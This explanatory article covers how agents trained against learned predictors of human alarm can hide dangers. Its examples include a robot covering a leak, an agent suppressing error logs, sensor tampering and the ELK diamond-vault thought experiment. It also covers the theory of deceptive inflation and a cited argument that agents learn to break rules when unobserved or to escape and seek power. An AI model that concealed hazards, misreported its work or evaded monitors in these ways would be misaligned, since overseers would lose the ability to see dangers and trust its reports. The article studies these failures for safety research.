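# Exploiting models that predict whether an observer would be alarmed

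## What does it mean to train an AI on predictions of human alarm?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a robot's workspace or a computer's file system, and receives a numerical score, called the reward. A training algorithm then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. For most useful tasks nobody can write down a formula for doing well, so researchers often take the reward from a second model, called a reward model, which learns from human judgements to predict how people would rate the agent's behaviour. An alarm predictor is similar, but it predicts whether a person would object to a situation, step in to stop it or find it disturbing, and its output penalises or blocks the agent.

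*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the exchange between agent and environment as a series of timesteps. In each one, the agent takes an action, such as a motor movement or a keystroke, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses the next action based on the history so far. The state is how the world actually is at that moment, including what nobody sees. The agent and its evaluator can receive different observations of the same state. For example, a robot may have touch sensors while the person judging it watches a video. Whether the evaluator is alarmed depends on the evaluator's observation.

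Suppose a maintenance robot looks after a machine that has begun to leak a flammable fluid, and the evaluator sees only the picture from one camera. The robot can repair the leak, leave it in plain view, or put a panel over it. Repairing the leak and covering it both produce a picture that looks safe, but the covered machine is as dangerous as before. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives an earlier example of this idea, in which an office-cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might cover the messes, disable its own vision, or hide when people are around to point out new ones.

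### Building an alarm predictor

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) describe the simplest method, which they tried on Atari games. A person checks each action the agent proposes before it reaches the environment. Harmless actions go through. If the person judges an action catastrophic, they substitute a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its normal reward. Software stores every state and proposed action with a label for whether the person blocked it. A classifier, the "Blocker", learns from these labels to reproduce the person's decisions. Once it does well on examples held back from its training, it takes over both the blocking and the penalising. The Blocker outputs a score, and Saunders and colleagues chose a cautious threshold above which it blocks, accepting some needless blocks in order to miss as few catastrophes as possible.

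Saunders and colleagues deliberately left the definition of a catastrophe to the overseer, so the system learns what counts as dangerous only from one person's reactions.

The person leaves because people are slow and their time is expensive. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's hours as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time per label, N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person must label for each catastrophic one. In their simplest game t was 0.8 seconds, N was 120 and ρ was 166, which comes to about four hours. But ρ grows as the agent improves. After the agent had learned to avoid the danger, only about one observation in 100,000 showed it, and collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would have taken 110 days. For a harder game, in which an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous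 places, they put the cost at a year or more. Speed sets a separate limit, since a person can block an action only where the environment leaves time to react.

Most learning from human feedback relies on a learned model for the same reason. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) called using human feedback directly as a reward "prohibitively expensive" for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. When they used a learned model to provide the reward instead, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Nobody corrected the model's scores on the rest.

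A model can learn to predict bodily reactions as well as button presses. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) recorded the finger pulse of four people as they drove a simulated car through a maze. When a person is startled or anxious, blood leaves the extremities and the pulse wave in the finger shrinks, sometimes before any collision happens. A network learned to predict the size of the pulse wave from the driver's view of the road. Its output became part of the reward for a self-driving agent, so the agent received more reward where a human driver would have been calm. Adding this signal to an ordinary task reward in suitable proportion sped up learning, and the mixture also worked better than the signal alone.

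*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot hand trained while an operator could take control by pressing a foot pedal. The pedal's position recorded whether the operator was in control at each timestep. Part of a predictive model learned the probability of a takeover at the next timestep, and the policy's training objective subtracted that probability, along with penalties for predicted failure and the model's uncertainty. The hand succeeded in 85% to 100% of its unassisted trials, depending on the task, compared with 60% to 83% for a version without the predictive model. Each figure comes from a single training run with a single operator, and the comparison measures the effect of the whole predictive model, not the takeover forecast alone. Yin and colleagues kept the forecast out of the reward because it "predicts operator behavior,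 not task cost".

### Danger, human alarm and predicted alarm

That remark points at a gap which exists before any model enters. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, wrote down when a person will take over from a robot. Given the action the person would take instead, the probability of stepping in is

Φ( value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c )

Here the expectation is taken over what the person *believes* the robot will do, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference into a probability. People step in sooner when the robot is heading for a glass jar than for a plastic one, because more is at stake. They step in less if they trust the robot or if taking over is a nuisance. So two people can react differently to the same dangerous robot even if both understand the scene correctly.

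Korkmaz and Bıyık also treat the absence of an intervention as evidence that the robot's actions were good enough. This seems reasonable for a robot loading a dishwasher in full view of its operator. But their formula calculates an action's value from the true state, so it doesn't account for an operator who stays calm because the danger is out of sight.

It helps to distinguish three questions: whether the state is dangerous, whether a person shown the observation would be alarmed, and whether the model predicts alarm. For the leaking machine, the answers can combine as follows.

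| What the robot did | Dangerous? | Person alarmed by the picture? | Model predicts alarm? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repaired the leak | No | No | No | Correct silence |
| Left it in view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct alarm |
| Left it in view, in lighting the training images lacked | Yes | Yes | No | Predictor error |
| Put a panel over it | Yes | No | No | Observer error |
| Spilled clean water that looks like the fluid | No | Yes | Yes | False alarm |

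A missed alarm is a dangerous state that the alarm predictor scores as unalarming. It is a *predictor error* if a person shown the same observation would have been alarmed, and an *observer error* if the person would have been unalarmed too. Since every missed alarm is one or the other, the probabilities add up:

P(missed alarm) = P(dangerous, person alarmed, model silent) + P(dangerous, person calm, model silent)

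If the predictor is perfect, predicting alarm exactly when a person would feel it, the first term falls to zero. The second becomes P(dangerous, person calm), the total probability of dangers that people would overlook. More labels of the same kind and a larger network can bring the predictor closer to this limit but not past it. Perfecting the imitation also removes a small benefit of imperfect predictors, which sometimes flag dangers that people would have missed, perhaps by luck.

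Checking with a person can correct only one of the two errors. If the model fails to predict alarm at a visible leak in odd lighting, somebody can show the picture to a person, record the alarm and retrain the model. If the leak is behind a panel, the person sees nothing wrong either, so their answer matches the model's and the error remains.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proved a version of this for reward models that learn from human comparisons. The person sees only observations, forms a belief about which sequences of states could have produced them, and tends to prefer the observations with the higher expected total reward under that belief. Let G be the true total reward of a sequence of states, and G_obs the total the person would expect from the observations alone. If each state always produces the same observation, the reward model learns G_obs rather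 than G, even from infinitely many comparisons, and the best policy under that model is the one that maximises the average of G_obs. In the paper's example, an assistant installs software and can redirect error messages to where the user never sees them. A user who takes a log without errors as a good sign will prefer the run in which the assistant hid its failure.

They note one exception, which they call unrealistic. A person who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would give correct feedback on average, even without seeing anything. In the leak example, a fresh panel would alarm somebody who knew that this robot covers leaks. So observer error depends on what the person expects of the agent as well as where the camera points.

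Whether a person is alarmed also depends on how much attention they are paying. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, could approve or refuse its commands one at a time, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well they do this. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and they caught it 13.6% of the time. A classifier that Anthropic designed to catch irreversible and destructive actions, rather than to imitate users, blocked 89% of the same commands. A model that perfectly imitated the testers would have let 86.4% through. The full command was visible on the screen, and the same people might have done far better with more time and a warning. Whether a person would be alarmed therefore has no definite answer until we specify which person, how attentive they are, and what they expect.

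Sensor tampering, which means changing instruments or records so that they no longer reflect the state, can cause either an observer error or a predictor error. If the robot puts an old picture of a dry floor on the camera's screen, a person would stay calm, as the model predicts, so this is an observer error. If the robot smears the lens, a person would probably want to know why the picture had gone grey, but a model trained without grey pictures may score this one as calm, which is a predictor error. The panel example involves no tampering, because the camera accurately shows a panel.

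The literature draws this line in slightly different places. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* classes interference with the reward model's observation, the human feedback or the code as "reward tampering". In "reward gaming", by contrast, the agent exploits a wrong score without interfering with the process that produces it. According to the paper, improving the reward model can in principle solve reward gaming. For the panel, this is true only if the improvement includes giving the people who label the pictures more information. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) uses "measurement tampering" only for cases where an AI system manipulates several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), best known for a thought experiment about a diamond in a guarded vault, covers both plans that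 alter the cameras and, more generally, futures that look fine on camera but are catastrophic.

### Preference models, success detectors and judges

Few researchers have trained agents against alarm predictors in the strict sense and then looked for hidden dangers. Most of the evidence comes from related models, so how far it applies depends on what those models predict.

A preference reward model predicts people's choices. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and the model gave each clip a total R such that the chance of preferring clip 1 was e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). Only the difference between the totals matters, so no particular score means "unacceptable". An alarm predictor does have a built-in threshold, because a person either pressed the pedal or did not. The two models are otherwise similar, so the result about G_obs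 should also apply to an alarm predictor, which would learn to score what people see because it is trained on their reactions to what they saw.

Success detectors predict whether a task was completed. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how learned visual reward models in robotics score a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction, and increasingly replace hand-designed rewards. The labels need not come from human reactions. Luo and colleagues trained one success classifier on a simulator's record of what had happened. This ties the training target to the simulator's state and removes the human observer from the training data, but the classifier is still limited to what the camera captures.

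Language-model judges follow written instructions. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) turns the score from such a judge, or from a probe (a small classifier that reads another model's internal activity), into a penalty during training, much as training on an alarm predictor would. A judge instructed to look for danger may detect more than a typical person does, as Anthropic's classifier did, so its misses have to be compared with a real person's judgments to tell whether they are predictor errors or observer errors.

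These systems and alarm predictors are used in the same kind of training loop, in which an algorithm pushes a policy towards whatever scores well and the score comes from a model with a limited view. Evidence that policies find undeserved good scores in one such loop is a reason to expect the same in another, although the rates will differ. Alarm predictors are probably easier to fool than success detectors. A success detector has to receive some sign that the drawer opened or the block moved, so the agent must at least make it look as if that happened. An alarm predictor gives its best score to a picture with nothing wrong in it, and an agent can often get such a picture by taking something out of view.

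## When does avoiding alarm reward hiding a danger instead of removing it?

An agent that loses reward for predicted alarm can increase its reward by making the state safer or by making the observation less alarming. Which earns more reward depends on how much effort each takes, how often a cover-up is detected, and what a person concludes from seeing nothing wrong. The leaking machine is a simple enough example to calculate this.

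### The leak in numbers

Suppose a safe machine is worth 10 and a leaking one −20. The training process directly subtracts 3 from the robot's score for repairing the leak and 1 for putting a panel over it. The rest of the score comes from a model that predicts without error how much a person values each camera picture.

When the person sees a quiet picture, they believe with probability q that the machine is safe, so the picture is worth 10q − 20(1 − q) = 30q − 20 to them. A repair always produces a quiet picture. A panel usually does too, but with probability d it leaves a visible trace, such as a drip below its edge, and the person then knows that the machine is leaking.

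| What the robot does | Average score in training | True return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repairs the leak | 30q − 23 | 7 |
| Covers the leak | 30q(1 − d) − 21 | −21 |
| Leaves it in view | −20 | −20 |

If q is 0.9 and the panel never leaves a trace, covering scores 6 and repairing scores 4. The two pictures look the same, so the person's judgement contributes equally to both scores, and they differ only because of the penalties for the robot's actions. The true difference of 28 points in favour of repair has no effect on training.

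Repairing scores higher only if 30qd > 2, or d > 1/(15q). At q = 0.9 this threshold is about 7.4%, so a cover-up that gives itself away one time in thirteen already scores lower than a repair.

A more suspicious person makes the problem worse, because lowering q raises the threshold, to 13% at q = 0.5 and 33% at q = 0.2. A generally suspicious person marks down the repaired machine as much as the covered one. A quiet picture also scores lower, so the robot loses less when a drip exposes the leak. If q falls below 0.1, repairing scores worse than leaving the leak in full view, while covering it with a traceless panel still scores better than leaving it in view until q reaches about 0.03. Suspicion favours repair only when the person reacts to something that covered machines show more often than repaired ones.

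### What the best-scoring policy looks like in general

The same reasoning applies to the general model of Lang and colleagues, in which the agent sees the full state. Write s for a whole sequence of states, O(s) for what the person sees of it, and B for the person's belief about which sequence s′ really happened, which can be any probability distribution, wise or foolish. The true total reward G, called the return, then determines the return as it looks to the person:

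G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible sequences s′. J(π) is the average of G over the sequences that a policy π produces, and J_obs(π), which training rewards, is the average of G_obs.

The gap between the two can go either way, so Lang and colleagues define two errors for each sequence:

- overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

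They then compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference's. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower than the reference's, which means people judge it more accurately but it does worse. They give the example of a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

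When q = 0.9 and the panel leaves no trace, covering the leak scores 6 but has a true return of −21, an overestimate of 27. Repairing it scores 4 and has a true return of 7, an underestimate of 3. Covering is therefore deceptive inflation relative to repairing. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because the underestimation error falls from 3 to 0 while the true return drops. That definition is broader than the name suggests, since covering the leak doesn't justify anything to the observer.

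Their central result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that each state always produces the same observation and that the reward model has learned G_obs from unlimited comparisons. Under these assumptions, a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy that is best by J but not by J_obs.

The proof is short. For every sequence, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, since one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging over a policy's sequences gives

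average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

Moving from the truly best policy to the best-scoring one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side rises. The left-hand side must also rise, which requires the average overestimation to grow or the average underestimation to shrink. Deceptive inflation is a growth in overestimation together with a higher J_obs, and overjustification is a drop in underestimation together with a lower J.

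The theorem classifies the failures but doesn't measure how common or how large they are. It implies nothing when the best-scoring policy is also truly the best. The agent doesn't need to have any intention, or even represent the person's beliefs, as long as the actions that mislead people score well.

Cleverer ways of giving feedback can't always avoid the problem, as a three-action example from Lang and colleagues shows. To apply it to the leak, we can ignore the costs and assume that a repair occasionally fails and leaves the leak in view, while a panel always hides it. The feedback can only rank pictures without a visible leak against pictures with one. If pictures without a visible leak rank higher, covering the leak is the best policy because it produces such a picture every time. If pictures with a visible leak rank higher, the best policy is to leave the leak alone. No ranking makes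 repair the single best choice, however people arrive at it.

The robot also has a reason to hide leaks it did not cause. In another example, an episode sometimes starts in a bad state by chance, and the best-scoring policy gives up some true reward to hide this.

### Where suspicion does help

In the software example, the evaluator is a user who reads a log. The agent has installed graphics drivers, worth 1, and can try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on its graphics cards. Success is worth 10 and failure −5. The agent can log normally, suppress error messages, or stop without trying. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r, which represents how much the user minds the concealment. A successful installation appears in the log even if error messages are suppressed. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user assigns probability p_hide to the agent having failed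 and hidden it, and the remaining probability to it never having tried.

A logged failure costs the agent 5 in the user's eyes, and silence costs p_hide × (5 + r). So suppressing errors scores better than logging them whenever

p_hide < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, honest logging scores higher than suppressing errors only if the user is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. If the installation succeeds half the time and the user puts that probability at 50% (p_hide = 0.5), suppression scores 4.5 and honest logging scores 3.5. The true return is 3 for suppression and 3.5 for honest logging.

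Suspicion, if it is strong enough, favors a successful installation over a hidden failure here, but it doesn't favor repairing the machine over hiding the leak in the earlier example. A successful installation adds a line to the log that a hidden failure cannot produce, while a repaired machine leaves no such evidence, at least on that camera. Training on alarm alone tends to resemble the leak example, because the only evidence of a good outcome is that nothing looks wrong, and a hidden danger can look the same.

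Even in the software example, suspicion can lead to a worse policy. If the installation has less than a one-in-three chance of success, the agent should install only the drivers and stop, which also produces a silent log. With a 10% chance of success and a user who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure, stopping has a true return of 1 but scores −4.4. The best-scoring policy attempts the installation with full logging, which has a true return of −2.5 and only serves to prove that the agent wasn't hiding anything.

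In the second example, the agent doesn't need to conceal anything. It can install NumPy, a Python library, with a default setting that logs only errors, so a successful installation is silent and looks the same as not trying. It can also install NumPy with a long log that the user would rather not read. When the installation has an even chance of success and the long log carries a penalty of 1, the agent does best by skipping the installation if the user thinks there is more than a 30% chance that silence means success. Below 30%, it does best by installing NumPy with the long log.

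Lang and colleagues tested these thresholds with a simulated user. They fitted a reward to the user's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of state sequences, then calculated the best policy for that reward. Across a range of penalties and beliefs, the behaviour switched where the formula predicted in every CUDA setting and in all but four NumPy settings. This confirms the algebra but is weaker evidence about large neural networks, because the method calculated the best policy directly and the agent did not have to discover it.

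### Correcting for what the person cannot see

If the problem comes from treating a person with a limited view as though they saw everything, an obvious remedy is to model the limited view. Lang and colleagues built the person's true belief B into the fitting procedure, so that it learned a reward under which a person with that belief would make those choices. They tested this in four settings where ordinary fitting led to a wrong action, and the correction produced the right action in three.

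In the fourth case, the CUDA example with p_hide = 0.5, the agent kept suppressing errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not errors were suppressed, so the user's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the user thinks each one is. A reward function can value success with suppression much too highly, value ordinary success correspondingly too little, and still predict every choice correctly. The best policy under such a function suppresses errors.

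Theorem 5.2 describes everything that the choices leave open. A return function G̃ fits the feedback exactly as well as the true G if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions: some assignment of rewards to states must produce it, and it must average to zero under the person's belief for every possible observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, as in the NumPy example, perfect knowledge of the belief recovers the true returns up to a constant. If it contains more, no amount of feedback will settle the matter, and some of the functions that fit lead to worse policies than the uncorrected method. One of the three successes came in a setting where the theory predicts ambiguity, and they put it down to luck.

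In the leak example, comparisons between quiet and leaking pictures reveal a difference of 30q. Someone who knew q and assumed that a leak behind a panel is exactly as bad as a leak in view could divide by q and conclude that a repaired machine is worth 30 more than a leaking one, whether or not the leak is covered. But that assumption has to come from outside the feedback, and a reward model with no information about panels has no basis for it.

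Estimating B is the larger practical obstacle, because beliefs differ between people and nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a complicated system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features they care about, and later work on evaluators' beliefs has taken up this approach. Lang and colleagues also prove that where there is no ambiguity, small mistakes in the assumed belief cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns. Another option is to ask the agent what lies behind the panel, but there are also impossibility results about training a model to report honestly.

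### When the predictor itself is wrong

The discussion so far assumes that the model predicts the person's reactions perfectly. Real predictors make mistakes, and a low error rate on the training data is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

Suppose people can see everything and never make mistakes, but only one training picture in 10,000 shows a leak in dim light. The model wrongly scores that picture at 10 instead of −20. This 30-point error adds just 0.003 to the average error, so a developer could easily miss it. Now suppose the robot can switch off a lamp but loses 1 point for doing so. With the lamp off, it scores 9 every time, compared with 7 for repairing the leak. A robot that picks the higher score will always switch off the lamp, so the error will affect every picture instead of one in 10,000.

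*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "error-regret mismatch". Regret measures how far a policy's true return falls short of the best available. Ordinary guarantees in machine learning depend on the mix of cases being the same in use as in training. Reinforcement learning breaks this assumption because the policy changes which cases arise.

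They call a set-up safe if *every* reward model with an average error below some limit ε leads to a policy whose regret is below a limit L. If the training data give some probability to every action in every state, a small enough ε makes the set-up safe. However, the ε for which they can guarantee safety shrinks with the probability of the rarest state-action pair, which is tiny in a large environment. Once a developer has fixed ε and L, the set-up is unsafe whenever there is a bad policy whose states and actions the data rarely cover, because the reward model can be badly wrong about that policy while being almost exactly right everywhere else.

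Collecting data more cleverly doesn't always help. If a hundred bad policies each visit a separate part of the environment, at least one of those parts gets no more than 1% of the data. Fluri and colleagues argue that chatbots are in roughly this position, because a harmful answer can be written in more styles than developers can label, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space.

Training for language models usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Fluri and colleagues prove that regret can stay high despite this penalty if, for every prompt, the reference model gives some bad answer a low enough probability. They expect real language models to meet this condition, since such models concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

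This worst-case analysis counts a set-up as unsafe if even one badly behaved reward model is possible, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than its worst case. Still, some experimental evidence is consistent with the theory. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2022) documented failures that appear when a learned reward model is reused to train a fresh, randomly initialised policy. Earlier work had mostly checked the agents trained alongside the reward model, where its mistakes are least likely to show.

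### Would training find the policy that hides?

The theorems describe optimal policies, which training seldom finds. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behavior the agent has tried. If the robot learns early on to repair leaks and never puts a panel over one, it will not learn that covering a leak scores two points more.

The proof of Theorem 4.5 works for any two policies, so any change of policy that raises J_obs and lowers J involves deceptive inflation or overjustification, even if both policies are far from optimal. A robot that sometimes leaves a toolbox in front of a small drip, and scores slightly better for it, has begun learning to hide leaks. It remains uncertain how often agents come across such changes.

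Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that sufficiently capable agents will almost inevitably come across ways to hide a danger instead of removing it. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world, not on the agent's internal workings. This includes reward models trained on human judgements, and therefore alarm predictors. Under such a reward, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying. Because no overseer catches everything, training rewards following the rules inconsistently, but consistently rewards following them "unless we can get away with it". Byrnes expects agents to learn the second pattern over many rounds of training.

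Byrnes also makes the much larger claim that such an agent would secretly copy itself out of the laboratory and seek power if it were sure of success. That claim concerns hypothetical future systems that plan ahead as people do, but a system can hide a leak without planning that way. The smaller claim about getting caught applies directly to alarm predictors, though several objections to it are serious.

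One argument is that a learning algorithm might settle on "follow the rules" by default because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes replies that game-playing agents already learn such exceptions, for example that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue. Simplicity can decide between rules that earn the same reward, but these two earn different rewards.

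A commenter on Byrnes's essay raised what is probably the best objection. The commenter argued that overseers only have to be good enough that the agent cannot exploit them systematically, and that it is unfair to assume a flawless adversary and flawed assistants. The leak example supports the objection, since catching 7.4% of cover-ups is enough to make repair the better policy.

But an average detection rate can mislead. Suppose half the machines are in places where a panel is detected 20% of the time, and the other half are where it is never detected. The average is 10%, well above the threshold. At q = 0.9, a robot that can't tell the two places apart does better by always repairing, which scores 4, than by always covering, which scores 3.3. A robot that can tell them apart scores 5 by repairing in the first place and covering in the second. The disagreement therefore depends largely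 on whether the agent can recognise situations in which nobody will find out.

Whether planted tests would help depends on the same question. Developers can set up situations in which misbehaviour only appears to be unobserved, and penalise the agent if it misbehaves. Byrnes thinks this teaches the agent to spot traps, and compares the agent to a prisoner who has been caught escaping several times and would still leave if the guards were gone. But the comparison assumes that the agent already wants to misbehave, as the prisoner wanted to leave before anyone punished him. A robot with no prior preference for panels might learn to repair, provided the tests look like the other situations it meets.

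Another commenter proposed making the reward model pessimistic by estimating its uncertainty about each situation and subtracting, say, five standard deviations from the score. This could work well against the dim-light trick, where the model has little data and its uncertainty should be high. It would do little about the panel, because people consistently judge quiet pictures to be fine, and a model trained on their judgements should have low uncertainty about them. Byrnes also worries that penalizing unfamiliar situations would discourage useful new ideas.

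One objection to Byrnes's larger conclusion is that rewards cover a limited period, so they cannot directly reinforce a scheme whose benefits come years later. Byrnes answers that people form plans far longer than anything they have been rewarded for. The objection does not apply to the leak, because the quiet picture is rewarded immediately.

Developers routinely train language models on human feedback, and the results have not been catastrophic. Byrnes accepts this and gives two reasons. First, this training is a weak optimiser that adds little to a model's abilities, and developers limit how much it changes the model to keep the output from becoming nonsense. Second, it rewards short-term results, which limits long-term power-seeking without necessarily eliminating it. Byrnes expects more trouble from heavier reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which by 2025 had already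 produced models that lied and cheated in obvious ways. Direct evidence that human feedback teaches models to mislead is less settled. Lang and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in its code and did not see the effect when they corrected one of its experiments.

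## Does an alarm predictor learn what is dangerous or what people notice?

People label an alarm predictor's training data by reacting to what they see. Most of the dangerous situations in that data also look dangerous, so the labels fit both a rule that raises the alarm when the state is dangerous and a rule that raises it when a person would notice something wrong. Only the first rule would raise the alarm for a dangerous leak hidden behind a panel.

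A model that receives only the picture people saw has little chance of learning what is dangerous rather than what people notice, because a repaired machine and a neatly covered one give it the same input. The network in *Visceral Machines*, for example, received only the driver's view. A model could learn either rule if it has information that the people lacked, or can work out more from the same information. For example, an alarm predictor might also receive readings from the robot's touch sensors, or the internal calculations of the model that plans the robot's movements. It could then contain the fact that the covered machine is still leaking. Whether training on human reactions would lead it to use that fact in its predictions is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

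### The diamond in the vault

In the 2021 thought experiment that gave the problem its name, Christiano and colleagues imagine a building that guards a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that no person could operate it, so an AI does. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge samples of this footage, and a second model learns to reproduce their judgements. The AI then searches for the actions whose predicted footage the second model scores highest.

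The second model does much the same job as an alarm predictor, and the search can exploit it in the same way as the robot with the panel. If the AI hangs a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and a thief takes the real one, the footage looks perfect.

But the predictor forecast that footage correctly, so it must have inferred that a picture would be hanging in front of the lens. Otherwise, it would have forecast an empty pedestal. "Knowledge" here means only information inside a model that helps it make correct predictions.

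Christiano and colleagues therefore add a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the answers were correct, people could reject every plan that loses the diamond, even without knowing how the tampering worked. Training the reporter requires examples with known answers, so the vault's first operator is a weak AI whose clumsy tampering anyone can spot. The researchers hope the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI tampers in ways that nobody can see.

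### Two reporters that fit the same labels

An honest reporter finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and translates that part into words. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the predicted footage and the list of actions alone.

| What happens in the vault | Person's answer: is the diamond there? | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
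| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief hangs a crooked picture in front of the camera and takes it | No | No | No |
| A thief hangs a perfect picture in front of the camera and takes it | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data contains only cases like the first three, both reporters get every answer right. The two would give different answers in the fourth case, but the person's label for it is wrong, so adding it to the data would favour the simulator.

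These label mistakes therefore do more harm than random noise. The simulator reproduces them and scores perfectly, while the honest reporter is marked wrong on each one. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to teach the honest reporter, error rates well below one in 10,000 are tolerable. If it takes a billion examples, people may have to label all of them without a mistake. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better, having an AI critic point out how the person might be wrong, and rechecking the few examples that influence the reporter most. They think such methods could work, and are more worried that the two reporters would score equally well even with perfect labels.

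One way to distinguish the two possibilities is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the onlookers, and then label the result. A reporter that simulates the onlookers would get these cases wrong. But a reporter that simulates an unusually thorough person, who checks for every trick a human operator might think of, would pass this test and still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands.

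Most of the literature on ELK follows this pattern of proposal and counterexample. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however the predictor reasons, so they rejected a proposal as soon as they could describe one coherent case in which it fails. Such a counterexample doesn't show that the failure is likely.

### Adding sensors

As a remedy, developers could add a second set of sensors, leave them out of the predictor's task, and show their readings only to the people who label the data. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how this could fail. The reporter might learn where the extra sensors are, perhaps from the developers' past habits, predict their readings too, and answer as a person who had seen all the readings would. This need not be much harder than simulating a person with one camera.

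A more ambitious version trains a model to predict any sensor's reading from a description of the sensor. Developers would install sensors at random places to collect training data, and later ask the model what a sensor elsewhere would show. But every description in the training data matched a real sensor. If the model can detect that the described sensor doesn't exist, the question is unlike any it was trained on, and its answer could be meaningless. And if the AI tampers with every sensor it finds, it would have tampered with the hypothetical one too, so the correct prediction is a false reading.

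People could also look for tampering afterwards, with experiments that a second AI designs, but an experiment can create suspicious evidence in an untouched vault. Counting the steps an experiment needs does not always distinguish real tampering from fake, because revealing old tampering can take more steps than faking it from scratch. The Alignment Research Center gives an example. Suppose that after 10N + 100 steps of tampering, it takes N steps to undo the work and reveal it. Revealing 200 steps of tampering then takes 10 steps, and revealing 2,100 takes 200. An AI could make an untouched vault look suspicious in little more than 100 steps, so by this measure the vault with 2,100 steps of tampering looks safer than the untouched one.

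Another idea is to alter a plan slightly and see whether the altered version tampers visibly. This fails if the plan is brittle. For example, the AI might first install a device that shuts itself off unless the next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance, so any altered version does nothing.

These cases are contrived, and the Alignment Research Center claims only that they are possible. Extra sensors also help an alarm predictor by reducing the number of dangers that people overlook, no matter which reporter results from training. If the people labelling the data have a camera behind the panel, the covered leak will alarm them, and even a perfect simulation of them will raise the alarm. Christiano and colleagues also favour many independent sensors, but they don't want safety to depend on adding more and more of them to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

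### Rewarding sensitivity to the state

The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas in early 2022, and its *ELK prize results* covers 197 proposals, which earned $274,000 in total. Several started from two vaults with identical footage, where one vault's diamond is missing. A human simulator, which answers as a person watching the footage would, has to give the same answer for both vaults, while an honest reporter gives different answers. Developers could therefore reward a reporter whose answers change with the predictor's internal state even when the footage stays the same.

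A simulator can earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness. If a person watching the footage would put the chance of theft at 5%, the simulator answers "stolen" in 5% of such cases, chosen by some irrelevant detail of the predictor's calculations. The answers vary, but they are unrelated to actual thefts.

A better version rewards answers only if they help another AI with a task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. Randomly chosen answers are of little use for this, at least if the other AI has limited computing power. But a reporter could encode information in its choice of words. If developers prevent this by stripping out the wording, it could encode the information in claims that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to proposals that only this second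 trick could defeat, because it is a further pessimistic assumption that the trick would be easy to learn.

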